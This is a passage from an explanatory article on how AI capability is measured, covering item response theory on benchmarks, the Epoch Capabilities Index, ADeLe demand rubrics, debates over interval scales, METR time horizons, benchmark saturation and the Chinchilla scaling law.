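The check can also find faulty questions. If all the answers depend on one ability, models that solve a given item should do better on the rest of the test than models that miss it. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a 2025 study by Truong and colleagues that looked for items that broke this pattern in nine benchmarks, including GSM8K. On the benchmark where the method worked best, experts confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions. Some had wrong answer keys, and in others the grading program had rejected correct answers.

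Psychometricians disagree about what to do with sound items that don't fit the model. Some remove them so that every item on the scale has the same unit. Others keep them and let discrimination vary between items, because removing items throws away information. Removal is also risky because deleting enough items can make almost any data fit the model, including noise.

### Too few models, and too many relatives

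Psychologists developed these methods for exams that many people take, but benchmarks usually have far more items and far fewer test-takers. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has results for 134 models on 500 items. Estimating a difficulty and a discrimination for each item would mean fitting 1,000 item values as well as 134 abilities, and only 134 answers bear directly on each item's two values. Models also come in families, so their abilities may cluster instead of following the bell curve that standard estimation methods often assume.

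Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied how much this matters. They simulated models' answers using realistic item values and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. Because they knew the true values, they could check how well four estimation methods recovered them. They tested the methods under three versions of IRT, in 18,000 conditions altogether. Two of the methods, marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo, were established but slower. The other two were variational inference, a faster approximation, and a neural network.

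The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle the size could give unreliable rankings and item values when there were few models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve. AI evaluations often combine a large benchmark with a small, clustered set of models. IRT may still work in such cases, but an evaluator who reports an item's discrimination should first simulate data of the same size and shape to check whether the method can recover it.

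The choice of software also affects accuracy. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found in its own simulations that py-irt, which uses variational inference, was substantially less accurate than the alternatives, and left it out of the tests on real benchmarks.

With enough models, estimates of difficulty can be very stable. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) took 1,000 open models' answers to MMLU's 14,042 questions, split the models at random into two groups of 500, and estimated every question's difficulty separately in each group. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.992. However, the 1,000 models included only 869 distinct ones, from 50 combinations of model family and size, so the two groups contained close relatives of the same models. The correlation therefore shows that the difficulties hold for this population,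 but it is little evidence that they would hold for a new kind of model.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most developers publish total scores, not answers to single items. Epoch AI therefore applies the IRT formula to whole benchmarks:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to discrimination. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study funded by Google DeepMind. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. The formula can still place all the models on one scale as long as shared benchmarks connect them. For example, if one group of models took tests 1 and 2, and another took tests 2 and 3, then test 2 connects the groups.

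The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. To show how to read the index, Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4). ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. A model with an index of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. A score of 80% corresponds to an index of about 152 on ARC-AGI but about 163 on WeirdML. A high score on WeirdML therefore implies more capability than the same score on ARC-AGI, even though the two tests are equally difficult on the index's scale.

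Epoch AI fixes the scale's units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Ho and colleagues' original units, which set the WinoGrande benchmark at zero, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65. As with Arena's ratings, only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch AI considers the scale linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. However, the forum essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that modelling assumptions determine those intervals.

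Unlike the index, METR's time horizon is measured in hours of skilled human work. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the index can combine many kinds of benchmark because it isn't tied to an outside quantity, but this also makes the result harder to interpret. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon.

Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjustment for each benchmark's range, because scores near either end give little information about a model's ability. Some scores come from developers' reports, which may be selective. To reduce the effect of this selection, Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards. It reports each index value with a range that has a 90% probability of containing the true value,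 given the method's assumptions.

Because Ho and colleagues work with benchmark totals, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately would double its weight, even though the questions and answers were the same. They could avoid this with item-level results.

A more basic problem is that the formula gives each model a single capability. Ho and colleagues say that this is not true of real models and that they chose it for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the formula accounted for 71% of the variation in scores on average. The errors were partly systematic. Several Claude models did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which requires understanding images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

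People fit a single index even less well. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an extension by outside researchers, points out that most people score nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI and near chance on expert science questions such as GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single index can put people ahead on one test and models ahead on the other, so the extension estimates four abilities for each test-taker. Epoch AI itself publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well at mathematics as we would expect from a model with a general index of 160.

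### Rating the demands first

IRT tells us that an item is hard but not why. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, published in *Nature*, reversed the order of work. They defined what makes a task demanding before they looked at any model's answers. Their system, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), works as follows:

1. Researchers wrote 18 rubrics, each for one kind of demand. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with three example tasks per level.
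2. They collected 16,108 items belonging to 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks.
3. GPT-4o read every item with every rubric and assigned a level, which made 289,944 ratings. A nineteenth number recorded how hard it is to get the answer by guessing.
4. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Meta's Llama family and DeepSeek on all the items, and other language models graded the answers.
5. For each model and each demand, they plotted the share of successes at each level and fitted a curve that falls as the demand rises. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

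For instance, a question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Most items make several demands at once, so a model might fail a chemistry question because of the arithmetic. To limit this, the curve for each demand uses only items on which no other demand is higher. For Llama 3.1 405B and knowledge of natural science, this left 3,785 items and gave an ability of 4.3. In the preprint of the same study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use this case to show how an ability differs from a percentage. The model got 62% of those items right. Adding 500 copies of every level-5 item would lower that percentage to below 40%, but it would not change the model's success rate at any level, so its ability would stay the same.

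The levels also help to explain results that look contradictory. One of the 15 models, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although both tests are supposed to measure mathematical reasoning. Its abilities in quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning and abstraction were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K item demands levels 2, 1 and 0 respectively on these scales, while OlymMATH Hard demands about 4 and sometimes 5. A reader who saw only one of the scores could conclude that the model reasons well or that it can't reason at all, because the tests demand different levels of the same abilities.

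Zhou and colleagues also checked whether each benchmark's questions require widely varying levels of the ability it claims to measure and low levels of all others. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both counts. The questions in a civil-service exam described as a test of logical reasoning varied more in how much knowledge of social and applied sciences they required than in how much logical reasoning. The researchers chose the cut-offs, so a benchmark that narrowly fails may still be useful.

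### How well demand levels predict success

An ability scale is more useful if it predicts results on new tasks. To test for this, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of the 15 models. Each predictor used an item's 18 demand levels and the guessing number to estimate the chance that the model would answer correctly. They compared this approach with two predictors that used the text of the question. One used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and the other was a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

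The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight for models that answered more items correctly. Discrimination (AUROC) is the chance that the predictor rates a random item the model got right above a random item it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates. If a model succeeds on 66% of the items that the predictor gave a 70% chance, the gap is 0.04. "Familiar tasks" are tasks that had other items in the training data.

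| Predictor | Discrimination, familiar tasks | Calibration error, familiar tasks | Discrimination, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.839 | 0.011 | 0.810 | 0.022 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.032 | 0.740 | 0.047 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.043 | 0.788 | 0.075 |

On familiar tasks, demand levels separated successes from failures no better than the fine-tuned model. On new tasks, they had a small lead in discrimination and a much larger one in calibration. When the researchers held back whole benchmarks, the demand-based predictor's discrimination fell to 0.75, with a calibration error of 0.04, and the other two predictors' performance fell much more. Once the items had demand levels, training the predictor took four seconds per model on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

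A discrimination of 0.75 is useful for deciding which model to send a question to, but too low to rely on for a single important answer. *ADeLe*, Microsoft's announcement of the study, gives a more favorable figure of about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure probably comes from the models' discrimination scores of 0.88 and 0.87, which are not percentages of correct predictions and apply to familiar tasks. On new tasks the scores were 0.85 and 0.84.

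These results are good evidence that the rubrics capture much of what makes items hard for models, but not that models have 18 separate abilities. The predictor was a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, and it learned directly from each model's successes and failures without using the ability profiles. Zhou and colleagues also report in the preprint that six of the scales predict almost as well as the full set.

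GPT-4o rated the items and was also the most predictable of the 15 models, so its ratings might partly reflect which items are hard for GPT-4o. This can't be the main reason for the results, because Llama 3.1 405B was nearly as predictable.

### What happens when new models arrive

New models affect the two kinds of scale differently. Epoch AI recalculates its index from all the data, so a model's value can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again. Epoch AI may also change the two reference models in future. Zhou and colleagues consider such shifts a basic weakness of methods that depend on a population of models, because new models constantly change that population. ADeLe calculates a model's abilities from that model's answers alone, so adding other models does not change them.

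IRT can avoid this weakness if an evaluator estimates the items' values once and uses those fixed values to measure every later model. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* does something similar, taking the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimating only the models' abilities. But fixed values can become outdated. If developers start training on a certain kind of puzzle, those puzzles become easier for new models than their old difficulty implies, and the new models' ability estimates come out too high.

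ADeLe's ability scores don't depend on other models, but they can depend on the mix of items. Suppose a model gets 80% of level-4 science items right when they only require recalling facts, and 30% when they also require difficult logic. If half the items are of each kind, its success rate at level 4 is 55%. Doubling the number of recall items raises the rate to 63%, and the ability score rises with it, although neither the model nor the rubric has changed. The example with copied items doesn't test this, because the copies had the same mix of demands as the originals.

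Strong models pose another problem for ADeLe, because the collection has few items at level 5 or above and so provides little data on where the best models begin to fail. To complete the curves, the researchers added an artificial point at level 20, where every model is assumed to fail, and gave it half the total weight in the fit. Ability estimates above 5 therefore depend partly on this assumption. OpenAI's o1 was the strongest model in the study, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Zhou and colleagues say that the scales need higher levels that remain compatible with the existing ones. IRT has the same problem when a model gets every item right, because then no finite ability fits its answers best.

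ADeLe has a clear advantage for tasks that nobody has tried, because a language model can rate a new item before any model answers it. Ordinary IRT can't estimate an item's difficulty until some models have attempted it. An older variant, the linear logistic test model, comes close to combining the two approaches, since it calculates an item's difficulty from features listed beforehand.

### Where people's judgement comes back in

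The main human decision in the Epoch index is which benchmarks to include. Epoch AI looks for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. Ho and colleagues think their original set probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. With more tests of writing or images, some models would have ranked differently, and the formula would have fitted a single capability to those scores just as easily. Using one ability rather than four is also a human decision, although data can show how well each option fits.

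ADeLe relies on human judgement earlier and in more places. Its list of abilities draws on research into human psychology, animal cognition and AI, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that all such lists depend on culture. Someone also has to decide what separates level 3 from level 4. To check whether others could follow the rubrics, the researchers had five people rate a sample of items. The raters' agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 is a common threshold for good agreement. They then worked towards a consensus, and GPT-4o's agreement with it averaged 0.86.

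People and GPT-4o therefore understand the rubrics in much the same way, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the levels have no ground truth. Nothing outside the rubrics establishes that level 4 in logic is as demanding as level 4 in social science, so comparisons between a model's abilities depend on how the rubric writers matched the levels. Romero and colleagues propose defining levels by the share of the world's population that would succeed, which would give the scales a common reference if anyone could measure those shares well enough.

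Still, ADeLe's judgements are easier to challenge than the difficulties in the Epoch index. A chemist who disagrees with a question's level can read the rubric's description, compare the examples and argue for a different level. Someone who doubts a benchmark's difficulty in the Epoch index can check the data and refit the formula, but the index doesn't explain why the benchmark is hard.

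## Whether equal steps on an ability scale mean equal gains

People plot ability scores against time and call the result "exponential", "steady" or "slowing". These words compare the sizes of gains, so they make sense only if the distances between scores are meaningful as well as their order. Suppose a new model takes the same test each year, and the scores are 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95%. In percentage points, progress speeds up and then slows, with gains of 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7. On the scale of item response theory, where a logistic curve relates ability to the probability of success, all five gains are about equal. If only the order of the scores is meaningful, we can space the marks on the axis however we like and turn any rising series into a straight line. Anyone who says that progress is slowing therefore has to justify the spacing they use.

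### Michell's objection and the test he asks for

Psychologists faced this problem before language models existed. Joel Michell divides measurement into a scientific task, finding out whether an attribute is quantitative, and an instrumental task, building procedures to measure it. He argues that psychologists skipped the scientific task. They assumed that qualities such as intelligence come in amounts, and Stevens's definition of measurement as assigning numerals by rule let them think they didn't need to test that assumption. Michell later called psychometrics a pathological science because its practitioners no longer saw that whether these attributes are quantitative was an open question.

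An attribute can have an order even if it doesn't come in amounts. For example, readers may agree that one letter is more tactful than another, and that a third is more tactful still, but there may be no fact about whether the two differences in tact are equal.

In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey found a way to test whether equal steps on a scale mean equal gains, which had seemed impossible for abilities because they can't be laid end to end like rods. Their method, additive conjoint measurement, needs only the order of results that depend on two things, such as which model attempts a task and how hard the task is. This invented table gives success rates for three models.

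| | Hard tasks | Medium tasks | Easy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Middle model | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Strong model | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The rows and columns all rise, as they should. The more demanding condition is called double cancellation:

1. The weak model does better on medium tasks than the middle model does on hard ones (30% against 20%). Easing the task from hard to medium is therefore worth more than improving the model from weak to middle.
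2. The middle model does better on easy tasks than the strong model does on medium ones (80% against 70%). Easing the task from medium to easy is therefore worth more than improving the model from middle to strong.
3. If these amounts add up, easing the task from hard to easy must be worth more than improving the model from weak to strong. The weak model should then do better on easy tasks than the strong model does on hard ones.

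It does, by 60% to 40%, so the table passes. If the strong model got 65% on hard tasks, success rates would still rise along every row and column, but the table would fail. No abilities and difficulties could then be added together to produce the results, whatever curve we used to turn the sums into success rates.

The same trade-offs define "equal steps". Suppose the middle model did exactly as well on hard tasks as the weak model did on medium ones, and the strong model did exactly as well on hard tasks as the middle model did on medium ones. Each improvement would then offset the same change from medium to hard tasks, so the two improvements would be equal. Luce and Tukey proved that if the cancellation conditions hold and the models and tasks are graded finely enough to find such matches, the result is an interval scale.

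One small table is weak evidence, because nine different values have 42 possible orders in which every row and column rises, and 36 of those pass. But a large benchmark contains many such tables, and a language model can attempt a task hundreds of times without getting tired or remembering earlier attempts, so evaluators are better placed to run Michell's test than psychologists were.

The Epoch Capabilities Index lets benchmarks differ in slope, so it doesn't meet even the simpler requirement that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every model. With Epoch AI's published values, a model with an index of 140 should score 24% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, but a model with an index of 150 should score higher on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML. The index's equal intervals therefore come from the assumed logistic curve, not from trade-offs of the kind Luce and Tukey described.

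### The reply from Rasch models

Defenders of psychometrics answer that the Rasch model is a probabilistic form of conjoint measurement. The model sets the log-odds of success equal to ability minus difficulty, so any table of success rates that follows it satisfies double cancellation. They argue that if real answers fit the model, the attribute has passed the kind of test Michell wanted.

Results on software tasks offer some support. In a 2026 analysis for METR, Alexander Barry compared about a dozen ways of predicting success from a task's length, testing each on task families left out of the fit. The best predictions came from giving every language model the same slope, much as in Rasch's model.

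Michell replies that the Rasch model depends on error in a way that measurement shouldn't. Distances on a Rasch scale come from how often test-takers fail items below their level or pass items above it. If a language model solved every item below its ability and none above it, its answers would place it between two items but wouldn't reveal any distances. Removing the randomness would thus leave only an ordinal scale, whereas a more precise thermometer still measures in degrees. Defenders of the Rasch model answer that the randomness belongs to the test-taker and not to the test, so improving the test couldn't remove it.

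*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that in METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts by one language model at one task were all successes or all failures. If the attempts had been independent, with the fitted chances of success, the figure would have been about 60%. The smooth curves therefore seem to come largely from differences between tasks of the same length, and less from luck on any one task. If so, the size of a step on the ability scale depends partly on how varied the test's tasks are.

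### The case against any y-axis for capability

A forum essay published in August 2026 extends Michell's objection to AI. Its author argues that no available measure of capability is a good y-axis, meaning one on which each extra unit is the same amount of "better". The argument rests on three premises:

1. The link function, the curve that connects ability to success, determines the intervals.
2. People choose benchmarks to suit the models of the day, so a trend partly reflects their choices.
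3. Answering items correctly is not the ability itself, and equal gains in one need not be equal gains in the other.

The link function can determine whether progress appears to speed up or slow down. Suppose models released a year apart score 50%, 80% and 95%. On the logistic curve the gains are 1.39 and 1.56 units, so progress speeds up. On the normal curve, another standard choice, they are 0.84 and 0.80, so progress slows slightly. Researchers can rarely tell from test answers which curve is right, because the two have almost the same shape. Costa found a similar effect for six models that took both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. With a logistic or normal link, steps between models were about the same size on both tests. In plain percentages the steps on MMLU-Pro were 1.3 times as large as those on MMLU, and with logarithms they were nearly twice as large.

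The choice of curve matters less for the broad picture. The essay calls this part of the problem relatively minor and notes that the Epoch index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order. A more serious difficulty is that the index assumes the same basic curve shape for every benchmark. Without that assumption, one cannot distinguish faster improvement in models from a change in how widely new benchmarks spread their scores.

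METR's practice supports the premise about benchmark choice. Thomas Kwa, a main contributor to its time-horizon method, writes for METR (2026) that it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. It is harder to establish whether this distorts the trends. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a change in the slope of its linear index indicates faster or slower progress, but other things people care about need not change linearly with the index.

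Changes in slope are worth examining because smoothly stretching an axis can turn a straight line into a gentle curve, but can't create or remove a sudden kink. An abrupt change of pace should therefore show up on any reasonable scale, unless the scale itself changes abruptly at that point. The index began to rise faster in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived, but the essay's author suspects that the scale changed then too, because many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning were introduced at about the same time. By the author's estimate, benchmarks released since then separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Scores on WeirdML alone showed no speed-up, which fits the suspicion, but this is only one test, and the author accepts that the evidence is far from conclusive.

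Answering test items is not the same as having the ability they are meant to measure, but the difference matters only for some claims. METR's November 2026 evaluation included tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Yet models were still improving exponentially on tasks that a program can check. A gain on the checkable tasks is therefore poor evidence of an equal gain in research judgement, but this isn't a problem for someone who wants a model for work like those tasks.

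### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon has units that anyone can understand. Kwa and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The method works as follows:

1. Skilled professionals do a task against the clock. The geometric mean of the successful times is the task's length. If there is no usable time, an expert estimates one.
2. Each language model attempts each task several times, and a program marks the results.
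3. METR fits a curve to each model's results, P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *t* is the task's length and β is the steepness of the curve. The time horizon is *h*, because the formula gives 50% when *t* = *h*.

With a horizon of four hours and β = 1, a model should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks. These times are how long the tasks take people, not the model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

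Hours have a true zero, so an eight-hour horizon is twice as long as a four-hour one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The horizon can double every 3.6 months without capability doubling at the same rate. The forum essay gives a counterexample. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of the next version, Opus 4.6, at 719, an increase of 426 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic axis, the update is 1.3 doublings, compared with about six between GPT-4, at four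 minutes, and Opus 4.5.

Both descriptions are correct about the hours. But a ratio scale of human working time isn't necessarily a ratio scale of capability, just as Scoville's ratio scale of dilution isn't one of pain. The essay suggests that the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. Steady growth in ability would then look exponential in hours. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six more percentage points of total score, so the same results give a steep curve in hours and a nearly straight line in scores.

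The logarithmic axis also needs checking, because equal ratios of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* tested this with 26 models and METR's 228 tasks, replacing the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve was close to straight for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The difficulty scale assumes a logistic link, but the flat stretch would probably appear on any other smooth scale too, because success rates hardly change with task length in that range. The curve may not stay straight for tasks longer than those in the data.

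METR is more cautious about its numbers than many people who quote them. Kwa writes that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because even if a model needs help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complex and take people longer to fix. He also had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He considers the slope of the long-run trend more important than the figure for any one model.

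An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports that view. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the trend line on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope, which determines the doubling time. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR had given the harder tasks to faster workers, but ErnestScribbler could not test for it without more data from METR.

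### When a new test replaces the old one

Tracking a trend across two versions of a test requires linking them, usually through models tested on both. The stretch Costa found between METR's old and new task collections corresponds to a slope of 1.21 on a logarithmic scale. Leaving out any one of the seven shared models gives a slope between 1.13 and 1.28, so no single model is responsible for the stretch.

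In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214. The gap between them grew from four doublings to almost six, though neither model had changed. This is the most extreme pair among the seven models, but the change of tasks also affected the trend. The doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Stretching the scale by a factor of 1.21 would by itself reduce 165 days to 137, so it accounts for most of the difference. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considers them an improvement overall.

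The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR reused the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

Better links require more shared models, spread over the full range of ability. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% stretch between METR's two versions would take about 31 models, if the noise and spread of scores stayed the same. Developers often withdraw old models, so evaluators have to collect the shared results before they need them. The 27-hour figure from November also comes from new tasks, so anyone who adds it to the older series needs such a link.

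### When models reach the top of a test

When Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. Later models can gain at most 2.4 points, so scores will level off however much the models improve.

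In principle, a logistic scale allows for the ceiling, since a rise from 95% to 99% is a larger step on it than a rise from 50% to 80%. But on a test of 100 items, the rise from 95% to 99% is a difference of only four answers, and a few errors in the answer key could hide it.

Time horizons have a ceiling too, because there are few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 collection take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. When METR added a stronger model in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that collection.

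Near the ceiling, the result depends more on the assumed curve. When Barry improved Opus 4.6's record by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very short tasks had made the logistic curve shallow, and without them it became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Other reasonable curves gave horizons for Opus 4.6 that varied by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the publicly available tasks also cut the horizon, to about seven hours, almost entirely because of five machine-learning research tasks.

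Replacing a saturated test brings back the problem of linking. Epoch AI considers GPQA and many other classic reasoning benchmarks saturated, and suggests new tests that add images, take longer or are harder to grade. Such tests may be more useful, but they measure somewhat different things, and older models will fail most of them.

### What order alone allows

An ordinal scale is enough for many useful claims about models, such as that one model is better than another, that the median model is better this year than last, or that a model is the first to pass the level a company has set for extra safety precautions. It also lets us compare two gaps when one contains the other. For example, the advance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 is larger than the advance from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 on any scale that ranks the three correctly.

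A scale that only ranks models is also enough to measure a lead in time. Suppose one company's model reaches a certain score in January and a rival's reaches it in July. The rival is six months behind at that level, and stretching the ability axis doesn't change this. If the rival is three months behind at a higher level, its delay has halved. This ratio is meaningful because a delay has a true zero. It doesn't follow that the gap in ability has halved, since the leader may be improving more slowly.

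To describe the size of a gain, it helps to use a quantity that has units and matters for its own sake, such as the number of software faults fixed in a week or the cost of fixing one. An abstract scale could become more informative if its steps matched such a quantity. In Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), Greg Burnham wonders whether a one-point gain at the top of the Epoch index translates into revenue. Even if equal steps on the index did mean equal gains in revenue, a user who cares about something else would need separate evidence.

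## What would count as a law of model quality

A formula that converted points on an ability index into revenue would be useful mainly if it also held for models other than those used to derive it. People who plan a training run want to know about models that don't exist yet, so they need something like a law. Researchers call quite a few formulas in this field laws, some with better reason than others.

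### Five marks of a law

Robert Hooke found in the seventeenth century that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. His law has five features that we can look for in other proposed laws.

| Mark | What it requires | Hooke's law |
|---|---|---|
| A stated form | An equation that connects measurable quantities | Force = *k* × stretch |
| Stable constants | New estimates of the constants agree with old ones | The same spring gives the same *k* tomorrow |
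| A stated domain | Limits outside which nobody should rely on it | It fails if the spring is bent out of shape |
| Success on new data | Correct predictions of results that nobody used to fit it | It works for weights nobody has hung yet |
| Support for "what if" claims | It tells us what would happen if someone changed one of the quantities | Doubling the weight would double the stretch |

A trend over time usually can't support claims about what would happen if something changed. If wheat yields have risen by 2% a year, we still don't know what would happen if farmers stopped buying fertiliser. A correlation has the same weakness. Benchmarks mostly rank models in similar orders, but training a model for one benchmark wouldn't necessarily raise its score on the others. A definition has a different problem, because no data could contradict it. In item response theory, a model has a 50% chance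 of correctly answering an item whose difficulty equals the model's ability, but only because the theory defines difficulty and ability that way.

A law doesn't have to be exact or concern only physical things. Weber's law, for example, is about which differences people notice.

### Predicting loss from size and data

The best candidate for a law of language models concerns loss, a model's error in predicting text. Developers split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

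In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and proposed this formula:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that an infinitely large model would still have with infinite data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data.

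We can try the formula on Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions. It had 70 billion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, or 1.4 trillion tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, published estimates of the constants, which give:

1. Penalty for size: 482.01 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 = 0.082
2. Penalty for data: 2085.43 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 = 0.075
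3. Loss: 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974

The formula also predicts how the loss would change if a developer used more data or parameters. Doubling either one would lower the loss by about 0.017 and roughly double the cost of training, so a developer with more money should increase both. We have good reason to trust these predictions within the range of the experiments, because the researchers chose *N* and *D* themselves instead of comparing whatever models companies had released.

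### The dispute over the constants

Hoffmann and colleagues had published different constants, with different implications for Chinchilla.

| Constants | *E* | *A* | α | *B* | β | Predicted loss | Gain from twice the parameters | Gain from twice the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 1.921 | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| Refit (2024) | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 1.974 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

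The original constants implied that about 70 tokens per parameter would have been best for Chinchilla. That was odd, because Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20, and two other methods in their paper supported 20. Besiroglu and colleagues didn't have the original data, so they read the losses of about 240 training runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart. Their refit implied about 20 tokens per parameter.

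The original fit was wrong because the fitting program stopped before it found the best constants, as one of the lead researchers later confirmed. The main text also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data penalty about 13% too large for a typical training run. A 2022 confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 was also suspiciously narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would take about 600,000 training runs.

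Outsiders found an error in the constants and the original team explained it, but the form of the equation did not change. The corrected constants are still not very precise. The estimate of *B* is 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293. A larger *B* can partly make up for a larger β, so quite different sets of constants fit the same runs almost equally well.

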